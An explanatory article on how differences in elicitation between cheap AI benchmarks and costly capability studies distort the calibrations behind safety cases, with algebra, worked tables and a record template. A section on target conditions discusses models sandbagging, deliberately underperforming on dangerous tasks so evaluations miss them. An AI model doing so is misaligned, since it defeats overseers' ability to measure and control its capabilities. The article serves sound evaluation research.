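# Elicitation differences between AI benchmarks and high-fidelity capability studies

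## Benchmarks, anchor studies and what elicitation means

Companies that develop large language models, and the government institutes that test them, want to know before a release whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a company's network. Realistic tests of this are slow and expensive, so evaluators rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a standard scoring rule that they can run again on every new model. A benchmark used this way is a proxy, a cheap, repeatable test whose score stands in for the result of an anchor study, which is an expensive and realistic study of harmful capability. Evaluators fit a calibration on the models tested both ways, and use it to predict a model's anchor result from its proxy score.

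A score depends on the model, the tasks and elicitation, which is everything that evaluators or users do to draw performance out of the model. If elicitation was expert on the benchmark and clumsy in the anchor study, the calibration also reflects that difference.

### Why evaluators predict

Cost is the main reason high-fidelity trials are run less often than benchmarks. *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*, by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, estimates that a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars to develop and a fraction of that for each later run, while a well-powered laboratory trial costs millions. Researchers might manage one such trial a year, but new models come out much more often. SecureBio suggests that a few good trials could anchor a large programme of cheap testing, much as vaccine researchers use an easily measured immune response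 to estimate clinical protection.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, write the proposal down as a regression. They want to predict uplift, the gain in people's success at a task when they have access to an AI model. They measure it as a ratio U, the performance of people with the model divided by the performance of people without it, and propose

U ~ β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ

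where each BM is a score on a public benchmark and each β is the change in uplift that goes with a change in that score. Evaluators would estimate the βs from older models, put in the new model's scores and read off its uplift. They would keep human trials for spot checks and for models whose predicted uplift passes a set threshold.

There is some reason to think this could work, since a model's scores on different benchmarks are strongly related. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, which covered only 23.3% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. It predicted the missing scores well enough to preserve 92.1% of the pairwise rankings between models, given a five-point margin. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) tested three models as attackers on simulated networks. Claude Opus 4.6, which then led the hacking benchmark Cybench, was the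 only one that could sustain a multi-step intrusion at every level of difficulty. This result is encouraging but weak evidence, because with three models the benchmark leader would come first a third of the time by chance.

Predicting a laboratory trial is also much harder than predicting one benchmark from another, because there are so few trials. The benchmark table had 2,604 known scores, while the table of public uplift evaluations that Vaccaro and colleagues compiled has nine entries. Five report a ratio, and none gives ratios for more than three models, so a line fitted for a single task has at most three points.

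*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) addresses the same statistical problem at Spotify, where a team wants to know whether an inexpensive offline test predicts how users will respond to a product change. One past pair of results is not enough, because it can't separate a stable relation from the peculiarities of one case. With several pairs, the team can measure the scatter and, after allowing for measurement noise, judge how far to trust the next prediction. Even plenty of data does not guarantee a useful relation. Across 183 changes in an archive of online experiments, Schultzberg found only a weak one, despite precise measurement on both sides.

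His method also assumes that the new case comes from the same population as the old ones, which he calls the strongest assumption in the paper. For AI models, a change in how evaluators run the test can break that assumption even when the model itself is typical.

### From a prediction to a claim of safety

Calibrations matter most when someone wants to conclude that a model is safe. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. The simplest kind is the inability argument, that a model is safe in some respect because it lacks the capability to cause the harm. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) phrases the claim as "the system is not capable of X, even absent any safeguards".

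Their template starts from a concrete danger, such as a model letting a technical non-expert find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could. Evaluators then choose proxy tasks for that danger, set a threshold score, and test the model. If the model scores below the threshold, they conclude that the danger is absent. *Safety Cases* (2024) sets the stricter condition that the model must fail the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning (further training aimed at those tasks).

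The weak point of the inability argument is justifying the threshold, such as why 40% on a set of hacking exercises should be low enough. Goemans and colleagues regard experiments with real people as the ideal basis for setting the threshold, and a calibration reuses such experiments. The evaluator takes the few models that have both anchor and proxy results, fits the relation between the two, and uses it to predict a new model's anchor result from its proxy score. If the prediction, with its margin of error, stays below the level of concern, the inability argument holds without a new trial.

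*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) observed that developers' system cards arguably make inability arguments already, though it expected other arguments to take over once models cross dangerous thresholds. Some reviewers doubt that evaluations can support inability arguments. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) sets out the counter-case that tests observe behaviour on particular tasks, whereas the safety claim is that a capability is absent, and that black-box behavioural tests cannot by themselves give the assurance a high-stakes release needs. If this objection holds for evaluation results, it must apply even more strongly to predictions of those results. Wrongly ruling out a catastrophic capability also does far more harm than a false alarm.

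### Two kinds of anchor study

In some anchor studies the model acts alone. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. A complete attack takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control of the network, and AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's model became the first to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended business networks on its own, so an inability argument is no longer available for that model and that kind of target.

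Such studies are rare because someone has to build a convincing network, and because a single attempt can use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) had AISI results at large budgets for ten models on capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver exploits a weakness to find a hidden string, and for five models on The Last Ones. Ranges also become less useful once every new model finishes the attack, because the results no longer show which models are stronger. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* warns that simulated networks without active defenders may soon reach that point.

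In other anchor studies, people use the model. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest such trial so far in a physical biology laboratory. It gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half had only internet access. The other half also had chat access to the leading models of three companies, but did not complete the core tasks significantly more often.

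Researchers disagree even about what to measure. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label because the word implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) calls uplift poorly defined and gives observations of how volunteers worked with the AI the same weight as quantitative results.

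These trials need recruits, a laboratory, ethical approval and months of work, and new models can come out before they finish. GPT-5 was released during Hong and colleagues' trial, and participants got access to it partway through. The trial is also hard to calibrate on because participants could switch freely between models, so its outcome reflects a mix of models and no single benchmark score corresponds to it.

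### The parts of elicitation

Some parts of elicitation concern the model itself, including its exact version, safeguards and fine-tuning. AISI tested two saved versions of Mythos Preview, and only the later one solved a second simulated network. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) scored refusals as zero when models took one of its tests alone, so a refusal could look like a lack of knowledge. Hong and colleagues used models with the safety classifiers switched off. Goemans and colleagues point out that a hostile state may have private data for fine-tuning that no evaluator can match.

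The setup around the model also includes prompts, tools and a scaffold. Prompts are the instructions the model receives. Tools are what it can operate, such as a web browser or a command line. The scaffold is the software that gives the model its tools, manages its memory and controls when it acts again. In the scaffold that McFadyen and colleagues used, once the running text passed 130,000 tokens, the model wrote a summary to replace the earlier part so that it could keep working beyond the length of text it could otherwise hold.

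Each run also has a token budget, which is the amount of text a model may read and write in one attempt at a task. AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens for easier capture-the-flag exercises, 50 million for harder ones and 100 million for The Last Ones, its more expensive test. Time limits serve a similar purpose, especially for human participants. "Number of attempts" can mean separate runs or submissions within a run, and reports need to distinguish the two. McFadyen and colleagues ran each task five times from scratch, and within each run of their main experiment the model could submit up to 999 answers. The value of those extra submissions depends on the feedback the model receives. In one condition it was told whether each submission was correct, and in the other only that its answer had been saved. They conclude that benchmark scores are "protocol-dependent".

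The last part is the user's skill, which benchmarks usually leave out because they have no user. Zhang and colleagues gave biology questions both to models alone and to novices who could consult several models, for up to 13 hours on the longest tasks. The models alone often scored higher than the novices who used them. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the participants with model access never uploaded an image.

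How much elicitation is enough depends on who the safety claim is about, because an intelligence service would get better results from the same model than a lone amateur would.

### A tuned scaffold and a chat window

These effects are hard to compare in percentages, because a model at 95% has almost no room to improve while a model at 50% has plenty. Evaluators often use logits instead. The logit of a success rate p is the logarithm of the odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), so a rate of 50% is 0 logits and a rate of 73% is about 1.

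Suppose a company's engineers spend weeks tuning a scaffold for a biology benchmark, and their model scores 73%, or 1 logit. The model would have scored 50%, or 0 logits, if a beginner had typed the same questions into a chat window. The company then runs its laboratory trial with beginners using a chat window, and an analyst pairs the trial result with the 73%. This is an elicitation mismatch, a difference in elicitation between the proxy run and the anchor study of the same model. In this example, the few other models in the calibration were treated the same way.

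A year later the company has a new model, exactly as capable as the old one. This time nobody tunes a scaffold, and the model scores 50%. The calibration therefore predicts a worse result in the trial, although beginners would do just as well with the new model as with the old one. This error makes the new model look safer than it is, and it can't be detected from the two scores alone. It arises because only the old model got the one-logit boost from tuning. The boost would have done little harm here if every model had received it.

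### When the tests need different abilities

A capture-the-flag exercise and The Last Ones would measure different things even if both used the same scaffold and the same 100 million tokens. The exercise tests one skill in isolation, while The Last Ones requires a model to chain dozens of steps across many machines. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* reports that models commonly do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to put the tasks in sequence or recover from their own errors. The gap is wider in biology, because laboratory work involves physical tasks, such as keeping cells alive, that written questions don't require.

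*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists the validity of proxy tasks and the adequacy of elicitation as separate assumptions, each of which a developer should have to justify. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) uses two relevant terms from psychological testing. A test has predictive validity if it forecasts a later outcome, and concurrent validity if it agrees with another validated assessment "under the exact same conditions". A calibration needs predictive validity, but without something close to concurrent validity, nobody can say why a forecast failed. Evaluators can rerun a test to remove a mismatch in elicitation, but a proxy that tests the wrong ability needs replacing, or at least a wider margin of error.

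The border is not perfectly sharp. A model may fail to chain steps because it plans badly or because its scaffold discarded the notes it needed. Researchers can find out which by holding the tasks fixed and changing the conditions. Hong and colleagues could not do this because their trial varied only whether people had access to the models. They offer two possible explanations for the gap between strong benchmark scores and weak laboratory results, but leave open how much each contributed. The benchmarks may miss what laboratory work demands, and the novices may not have known how to get good help from the models.

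## How different test conditions distort the fitted relation

In the tuned-scaffold example, one model gained one logit on the benchmark and its successor gained none. A real calibration involves several models, and evaluators may have elicited some more fully than others in either test. Those differences can shift the fitted line, tilt it or leave it unchanged. The effect depends less on their average size than on how they vary with the models' capability.

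### The shortfall model

The target conditions are the elicitation that the safety claim is about, for example what a small criminal group could manage. A shortfall is how far a test result lies below what the same model would score under those conditions. Let θ (theta) stand for a model's capability under the target conditions, expressed as the logit of the benchmark score it would get there. The two tests then give

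x = θ − s_x

y = a + bθ − s_y

where x is the proxy score and y the anchor result, both in logits, and s_x and s_y are their shortfalls. In a trial with people, y can be the logit of the share of assisted participants who succeed. The constants a and b describe the true relation, which is what the analyst wants to know. Take a = −3 and b = 1. A model that solves half the benchmark (θ = 0) then succeeds in about 5% of anchor attempts, and a model needs θ = 3, or 95% on the benchmark, to reach 50%.

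The same study can have a shortfall for one claim and none for another. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial may have no shortfall for a claim about novices with chat access, but it probably has a large one for a claim about trained virologists with custom software. A shortfall can also be negative, meaning that the result lies above the target. This happens, for example, if government experts run a simulated attack with 100 million tokens per attempt and the claim is about a lone amateur.

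Nobody observes θ. The analyst has only x and y for each model and fits a straight line by least squares, whose slope is the covariance of x and y divided by the variance of x. (Variance measures how spread out a quantity is across the models, and covariance how far two quantities rise and fall together.) Substituting the two equations gives

cov(x, y) = b·var(θ) − cov(θ, s_y) − b·cov(θ, s_x) + cov(s_x, s_y)

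var(x) = var(θ) − 2cov(θ, s_x) + var(s_x)

and therefore

fitted slope = [b·var(θ) − cov(θ, s_y) − b·cov(θ, s_x) + cov(s_x, s_y)] / [var(θ) − 2cov(θ, s_x) + var(s_x)]

The constant a drops out because a constant does not vary with anything. The intercept is the mean of y minus the slope times the mean of x, so any error in the slope carries over into the intercept.

### What each term does

Without shortfalls only b·var(θ) and var(θ) remain, and the slope is b, as it should be.

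The term cov(θ, s_y) is positive when the anchor study lowers strong models' results more than weak models' results. Anchor results then rise more slowly than capability does, and the fitted line is too flat. The same pattern on the benchmark usually makes the line too steep, because strong models' scores move closer to those of weaker models and the same rise in anchor results occurs over a narrower range of x. This is why cov(θ, s_x) appears twice in the denominator and only once, multiplied by b, in the numerator.

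The term var(s_x) measures how uneven the benchmark conditions were. It appears only in the slope's denominator, so unevenness unrelated to capability flattens the line. The slope has no var(s_y) term, so anchor conditions that vary for unrelated reasons scatter the points around the line without tilting it on average. Luck also flattens the line when it affects the proxy scores, but only adds scatter when it affects the anchor results.

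The last term, cov(s_x, s_y), is positive and raises the slope when both tests elicited the same models poorly, perhaps because the evaluators had little time to learn how to prompt them. *Some Aspects of Measurement Error in Linear Regression of Astronomical Data* (2007) describes the corresponding effect on correlations, in which errors that run in the same direction as the true relation make the observed correlation spuriously strong. A tight fit between a benchmark and an anchor study may therefore partly reflect which models the evaluators tested with care.

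Economists know the benchmark half of this formula from survey data. *Characterizing Measurement Error in the German Socio-Economic Panel* (Thurow, 2025) compared the earnings people reported in a survey with what their employers reported to social security, and found that the survey errors were negatively correlated with true earnings. Its expression for the slope in that case is the one above with s_y = 0 and −s_x in place of the survey error.

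The fitted slope is steeper than b when the correlation between θ and s_x exceeds the standard deviation of s_x divided by that of θ. The slope has the wrong sign when the correlation exceeds the inverse of that ratio. Because a correlation can't exceed 1, a reversal requires benchmark conditions to vary more than capability. This is unlikely across several generations of models, but it could happen among a handful of competing models released in the same quarter.

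The spread of capability also matters for milder distortions. Suppose the benchmark shortfalls vary at random with a standard deviation of half a logit. The fitted slope is then 80% of b if capability has a standard deviation of one logit, but only 50% of b if that standard deviation is half a logit. Thurow found a similar contrast in the earnings data, where the survey errors did little harm to regressions on the level of earnings but more to regressions on changes between periods.

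Poor test conditions can exaggerate a fitted relation as well as weaken it. Random error in x weakens the relation, but *A toolkit for measurement error correction, with a focus on nutritional epidemiology* warns that systematic error that depends on the true value can bias an estimated relation towards zero or away from it.

### When every model loses the same amount

If s_x and s_y are the same for every model, all the covariances are zero, var(s_x) is zero too, and the slope is b. Only the intercept moves. Putting θ = x + s_x into the second equation gives

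y = (a + b·s_x − s_y) + bx

so the benchmark shortfall raises the line by b·s_x and the anchor shortfall lowers it by s_y.

If the anchor shortfall is 1 logit and the benchmark has none, every prediction is one logit too low. A predicted 20% then corresponds to a true 40%, and a predicted 50% to a true 73%. The points on the scatter plot would still lie on a straight line with the right slope, so no statistical check on the fit could detect the error.

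If b = 1 and the two shortfalls are equal, they cancel and the fitted line is the true one, but the evaluator must still enter a fully elicited proxy score. Suppose both tests fell one logit short for every model in the calibration, and a new model has θ = 3, which corresponds to a true anchor result of 50%. Under the old benchmark conditions it scores x = 2, and the line gives −1 logit, or 27%. That correctly predicts what another equally weak anchor study would find, but underestimates what the attackers in the safety claim could do. Entering the fully elicited score, x = 3, gives the correct 50%.

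The cancellation also depends on b. If b = 0.5, a logit lost on the benchmark corresponds to only half a logit in the anchor study, so shortfalls of 1 logit in both tests leave the fitted line half a logit too low. Even a perfectly elicited proxy score would then produce a prediction that is too low.

An analyst may use the calibration to forecast either the result of the anchor study as its organisers would run it or the result under the target conditions. A constant benchmark shortfall doesn't distort either forecast, provided the next model has the same shortfall. A constant anchor shortfall doesn't distort the first forecast, but it makes the second too low, and a safety case needs the second.

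### When strong models lose more

Suppose a is still −3, b is still 1 and there is no shortfall on the benchmark, but the anchor shortfall grows with capability as s_y = 0.4θ. Three models with θ = 0, 1 and 2 take both tests. Their anchor results are −3, −2.4 and −1.8 logits, which lie exactly on a line with slope 0.6. The evaluators then extrapolate that line to stronger models.

| Capability θ | Benchmark score | True anchor result | Fitted line |
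|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (in the fit) | 50% | 5% | 5% |
| 1 (in the fit) | 73% | 12% | 8% |
| 2 (in the fit) | 88% | 27% | 14% |
| 3 (predicted) | 95% | 50% | 23% |
| 4 (predicted) | 98% | 73% | 35% |
| 5 (predicted) | 99% | 88% | 50% |

At θ = 4, the line predicts a success rate of 35%, but the true rate is 73%. It puts the 50% success point at x = 5 instead of 3. An evaluator who used this line to set a threshold would set it two logits too high and miss dangerous capability in that range. In raw benchmark scores, those two logits are the difference between 95% and a little over 99%, so the benchmark would also need very few faulty questions to show that a model was approaching the threshold.

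The perfect fit hides errors of up to 0.8 logits among the three anchored models. A fourth anchor study run the same way wouldn't expose the problem either. If the evaluators tested the model with θ = 4, they would get 35%, as the line predicted, and could reasonably report that their calibration had passed a test on new data. But that test would confirm only that the calibration predicts the results of under-elicited anchor studies.

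A fixed token budget is one plausible cause of this pattern. McFadyen and colleagues found that fixed budgets can increasingly understate the capability of newer models, which solve harder tasks when they have more tokens. In the example, the shortfall grows in proportion to capability, but it may instead stay small until the tasks need more tokens than the budget allows, and then rise quickly. In that case, the early points would give hardly any warning.

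If instead the benchmark has the growing shortfall and the anchor study has none, the fitted slope is wrong, but the predictions are right as long as the pattern continues. With s_x = 0.4θ, the three models score 0, 0.6 and 1.2, and the fitted slope is 1.67 rather than the true value of 1. The model with θ = 4 scores 2.4 under those conditions, and the line correctly gives 73%. If someone then improves the benchmark run so that the same model scores 4, the line wrongly predicts 98%.

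### When strong models lose less

Some shortfalls shrink as models improve. In the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, OpenAI's models did better on this software engineering test in Codex, the company's own coding tool, than in a scaffold with only a command line. The gap was 25% for GPT-5 and 4% for the later GPT-5.4. A stronger model may be able to work out for itself what a good scaffold used to supply. Or OpenAI may have trained the newer model on more command-line work, in which case the smaller gap would reflect general capability less.

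An anchor study run on a bare scaffold could therefore understate weak models the most. Suppose it understates the models with θ = 0, 1 and 2 by 1.2, 0.8 and 0.4 logits. The fitted slope is then 1.4, and the line runs below the truth for these models and meets it at θ = 3. Beyond that point the shortfall stays at zero, but the line keeps climbing at the same rate, so its predictions are too high. At θ = 4 it predicts 80% instead of 73%, and at θ = 5 it predicts 94% instead of 88%. These errors are smaller than those from a shortfall that grows with θ at the same rate, and they are cautious because they overestimate capability.

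A single anchor study can combine both patterns if a bare scaffold lowers weak models' scores more and a tight token budget lowers strong models' scores more. Which effect is larger may vary across capability ranges. An evaluator who knows only that the anchor was under-elicited can't tell whether the slope is too steep or too flat.

### One bad run among three models

Most anchor studies cover so few models that a single badly elicited run can matter more than any general pattern. Suppose one of the same three models, with θ = 0, 1 and 2, loses one logit in one test, perhaps because a tool failed, and all the other results are perfect. The evaluators then use the fitted line to predict the anchor result of a fully elicited model with θ = 4, whose true result is 73%.

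| Model that loses one logit | Prediction if it lost it on the benchmark | Prediction if it lost it in the anchor study |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest (θ = 0) | 54% | 90% |
| Middle (θ = 1) | 62% | 66% |
| Strongest (θ = 2) | 95% | 30% |

The average shortfall is the same in every cell, a third of a logit in one of the two tests, but the predictions range from 30% to 95%. The worst cell for safety is the one in which the strongest model does badly in the anchor study. This is also likely to happen by accident, because the strongest model is usually the newest, and evaluators have had the least time to learn how to use it.

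If the strongest model loses a logit in both tests, the prediction is 73% again, because its point moves down and left by equal amounts and, with b = 1, stays on the true line. More generally, y = a + bx holds for every model if each model's anchor shortfall equals b times its benchmark shortfall, however much the conditions varied between models.

This is the algebraic argument for matching the conditions of the two tests, but it depends on the logits lost on each test, and identical settings don't guarantee equal losses. The same cap of 2.5 million tokens might have no effect on a model's success on an easy capture-the-flag exercise but eliminate most of its success on a 32-step network attack. How much budgets and scaffolds change scores is an empirical question, as is the size of each covariance in a given calibration.

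### Conditions that change after the fit

A calibration that was accurate when it was fitted can give wrong predictions for later models. Suppose both tests met the target conditions for every model in the fit, and a new model has a true anchor result of 50%. Its benchmark score falls 0.8 logits short because the evaluators had no time to adapt the scaffold. With b = 1, the calibration predicts 31%. The error in logits is b times the change in shortfall, so with b = 1.5 the prediction would be 23%.

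Better elicitation causes the opposite error. If the old benchmark runs all fell 0.8 short and the new one does not, the calibration predicts 69% for the same model and raises a false alarm. This mistake is easy to make because improving a test is normally good practice. An evaluator with a better scaffold has to either rerun the old models on it or keep the old scaffold for the calibration and use the better one for other purposes.

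On 12 February 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI made a major upgrade to the scaffold, computing environments and token limits of its version of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems from real projects. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that performance improved significantly as a result. Anyone who had fitted a calibration to the old scores and then entered new ones would have mistaken the upgrade for a jump in capability. Epoch AI changed the version number, re-evaluated key models and left the earlier results out of its default graph, which is what a careful user of the scores would need.

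Small changes can accumulate too. Epoch AI's log for the next day lists new tools for some OpenAI models, a correction to how it counted tokens for Google's models, and two outside scaffolds. Epoch AI expected none of these to affect existing scores, but an analyst who fits a calibration on scores from several months needs each score's version number to check that.

### A forecast that pooled two kinds of run

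SWE-bench Verified also provides a real example of a fit that mixed test conditions. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale and colleagues, early 2025) predicted how well agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks) would do by the start of 2026. It used a model's release date to predict its Elo rating, a score based on people's preferences between two models' answers, and then used that rating to predict a benchmark result. Here the Elo rating is the proxy, and SWE-bench Verified is the costlier measurement.

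Pimpale and colleagues combined benchmark results from their own runs, which used a simple scaffold, with results from the public leaderboard. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% in their runs and 62.2% on the leaderboard. The two scores differ by 1.2 logits, but the fit pairs both with the same rating.

SWE-bench explains that the leaderboard's top entries ranged from simple loops to systems that retrieve relevant text before answering and systems that make many attempts and review them. Pooling such entries with simple runs only adds scatter if they are spread evenly over weak and strong models, but it changes the fitted slope if they come mostly from the strongest models. With θ = 0, 1 and 2, a true slope of 1, and only the strongest model taken from the leaderboard, a gap of 1.2 logits raises the fitted slope to 1.6.

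Pimpale and colleagues accounted for elicitation by giving two forecasts for the beginning of 2026. They expected agents with little elicitation to solve 54% of SWE-bench Verified and the best agents to solve 87%. They warned that their approach left out recent gains from letting models use more computation while working on a problem, and some of them thought the estimates were too conservative.

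The high forecast was somewhat above the best score at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives as 80.9%. Human forecasters made nearly the same error. The median forecast among the 421 people in the survey that Epoch AI analysed was 88%.

The low forecast missed by much more, in the other direction. In February 2026 the SWE-bench team ran current models on one minimal scaffold whose only tool was a command line. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, welcomed the results because the companies had not reported the scores themselves. According to gu-log's blog post *SWE-bench February Exam Results Are In* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 came first with 76.8% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 74.2%. Anthropic had released Opus 4.5 in November 2025, so a model available at the forecast date scored almost 23 percentage points, or about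 one logit, above the low forecast.

| Type of agent | Forecast for early 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Little elicitation | 54% | 76.8% |
| Best agents | 87% | 80.9% |

The forecasts for the two kinds of agent were 33 points (1.7 logits) apart, but the outcomes were only 4 points apart, about a quarter of a logit. The simple scaffold's disadvantage had nearly vanished, at least on this benchmark, which fits the pattern of a shortfall that shrinks as models improve. A forecast that assumes the old disadvantage still holds will underrate agents with simple scaffolds even if it gets overall progress right.

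Pooled data may not be the only cause of the miss. Models may have improved faster than their ratings implied, and the SWE-bench team's minimal scaffold differed from the one Pimpale and colleagues used. Running Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the newer scaffold would show how much of the logit came from the change of scaffold. Without that run, the comparison between forecast and outcome has the same weakness as the original fit.

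These numbers are now out of date. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), an archived leaderboard last updated in September 2026, lists Claude Opus 5 at 97% with the same kind of minimal agent. At that level, better models or better scaffolds can barely raise the score.

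## Recording the conditions of both tests

An analyst can't estimate a shortfall until the target conditions have been written down. The analyst also needs the conditions of the proxy run and the anchor study recorded in the same form, to see where they differ from the target and from each other.

### Choosing the target conditions

A usable target specifies an actor and their skill, money, time and access to the model. For example, "a biology graduate with $1,000, three months and an ordinary chat subscription" is specific enough to test against, whereas "a malicious user" could be anyone from a teenager to an intelligence service. Access affects what the actor can do with the other resources. A subscriber has to get past the company's safeguards, but someone who has stolen or downloaded the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) can fine-tune the model to remove its refusals.

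*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, distinguishes two purposes of elicitation. Human-bounding elicitation puts an upper limit on what a human adversary could achieve by prompting the model, fine-tuning it or building software around it. Generalization-bounding elicitation puts an upper limit on what the model itself might do if something in real use unlocks dangerous behaviour not seen in testing. Evaluators use much the same techniques for both, but need different evidence that each limit holds.

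To put an upper limit on what a human adversary could get from a model, evaluators have to compare the test team's labour and skill with the adversary's. Redwood Research gives the example of a test team of 100 full-time contractors, who would outnumber the likely pool of lone-wolf terrorists and probably be more skilled. The team could not match the whole open-source community, but it can adopt the better scaffolds that community publishes over time as easily as a terrorist can, provided that it reruns its tests. Evaluators should therefore record a date as well as an actor when they describe the target conditions.

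The model's own behaviour is harder to bound because a model might sandbag, or deliberately underperform, on a dangerous task. A list of tools and budgets would not reveal this. Evaluators can fine-tune the model on dangerous tasks to remove the behaviour, but this only works if the model sandbags on the training tasks. Redwood Research imagines ten dangerous tasks, five for training and five for testing. If the model sandbags on only one task and that task is in the test set, the training may not remove the sandbagging. If strong models sandbagged in the anchor study but not on the benchmark, the fitted line would be too flat, and giving both tests the same settings would not correct it.

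### Average performance or best performance

The target also has to specify average or best-case performance. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) describes a kind of study designed to measure best-case performance. In an open-world evaluation, researchers give an agent a long, messy task, usually in a real setting, run it only a few times and read the logs closely. They can spend heavily on each attempt and step in when something incidental stops the agent, such as a website's test for bots. Researchers can't step in by hand across hundreds of benchmark tasks, so the same obstacle may count as a failure on a benchmark.

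Claude Mythos Preview took full control of the network in three of ten attempts at The Last Ones. A report could describe this as an average success rate of 30% or as a best result of full network control. The average matters to an attacker who would be exposed by one failed attempt. An attacker who can retry unnoticed needs only one success, and ten independent attempts, each with a 30% chance of success, give a 97% chance of at least one.

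A single success in an open-world evaluation can help show the upper limit of an AI's capability, but it is hard to use in a calibration. One success in one attempt is an observed rate of 100%, which has no finite logit, so the analyst can't plot it on the vertical axis. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that one success is weak evidence of how a typical attempt would go, and that chance differences between runs can exceed the differences between agents. They recommend that researchers who can afford it report measures such as the success rate per dollar alongside the best result.

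### What to write down

The record has one column each for the proxy, the anchor study and the target, and a row for each part of elicitation.

| Part of elicitation | What to enter in each column |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, date of access, reasoning setting |
| Safeguards | Refusal training and safety filters: on, off or reduced |
| Fine-tuning | Number of training examples and the tasks they came from |
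| Prompts | Full text, and whether the model knew it was in a test |
| Scaffold and tools | Names, versions and internet access |
| Tokens | Total read and written per attempt: the limit and the amount used |
| Time | Hours the model was active, and hours elapsed |
| Attempts | Runs per task, submissions per run, and whether the score is an average or counts any success |
| Help during the run | Number of interventions and the reason for each |
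| User | Relevant experience, and hours of practice with the model |
| Preparation | Engineer-weeks and money spent on prompts and scaffold |
| Failed runs | Number repaired, repeated or excluded, with reasons |

The token row lists the number of tokens used because a limit has no effect if no run approaches it. If every attempt stops by itself after 3 million tokens, a cap of 50 million gives the same result as a cap of 100 million. An unknown entry should stay blank, because copying the value from the neighbouring column would assume that the two tests had the same conditions, and the record is meant for checking whether they did.

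### Converting turns and hours to tokens

Many evaluators limit an agent by turns or by hours instead of tokens. A turn is one action by the model and the reply from its tools. To convert turns, the analyst needs three averages from the logs: the tokens in the opening instructions (p), the tokens that the model writes per turn (w) and the tokens that the tools return per turn (r). If the scaffold sends the whole running text back to the model at every turn, the totals after T turns are

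tokens written = Tw

length of the running text = p + T(w + r)

tokens read and written = T(p + w) + (w + r)·T(T − 1)/2

With p = 2,000, w = 500, r = 1,500 and a cap of 50 turns, the model writes 25,000 tokens, the running text reaches 102,000, and the total read and written is about 2.6 million. A paper could report any of these as the number of tokens used, so the record should also state how tokens were counted. The total read and written grows much faster than the number of turns. Raising the cap to 100 turns almost quadruples it, to 10 million, unless the scaffold shortens the running text. The scaffold that McFadyen and colleagues used shortened it at 130,000 tokens. With that threshold, each turn adds at most roughly 130,000 tokens to the total, so a cap of 500 turns allows no more than about 65 million.

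If a test's limit is in hours, the analyst first converts it to turns. A model that writes v tokens per second, spends a share f of the elapsed time writing, and averages w tokens per turn completes about 3,600·v·f/w turns an hour. At 50 tokens per second and 500 tokens per turn, with half the time spent writing, the model completes 180 turns an hour, so the 50-turn cap is equivalent to about 17 minutes. A faster server allows more turns per hour, so two tests with equal time limits can have different token budgets.

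This conversion fails when the agent's activity varies. Kapoor and colleagues had an agent build a simple app and submit it to Apple's App Store, which took about 45 minutes and $25 in tokens. The agent then spent about $975 over ten days checking whether Apple had approved the app. Extrapolating from the first 45 minutes to ten days would give about $8,000, eight times the real cost. Partway through the wait, the agent cut its costs from $35 an hour to $3 without being asked. When activity is this uneven, the analyst needs token counts from the logs.

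### A record filled in

The App Store run is a good example because Kapoor and colleagues disclosed most of its conditions. Their main worry is that agents could flood the store with spam, which is a mild harm, but the same kind of record would work for a simulated attack. Suppose an analyst wants to predict success at publishing apps from scores on SWE-bench Verified. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) cites a score of 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, the model that Kapoor and colleagues used. In the table below, a question mark means the analyst still has to trace the entry, and the target is an assumption about what a spammer would do.

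| Part of elicitation | Proxy: SWE-bench Verified | Anchor: App Store run | Target: a spammer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Opus 4.6, "Thinking Max" | Claude Opus 4.6, adaptive thinking | Any model on sale |
| Safeguards | ? | ? | As sold |
| Knew it was in a test | ? | Yes | No test |
| Scaffold | ? | OpenClaw, close to its default settings | Any public scaffold |
| Cost per attempt | ? | About $1,000, of which $25 for building and submitting | Under $50 |
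| Elapsed time | ? | 45 minutes of work, then ten days of waiting | Weeks |
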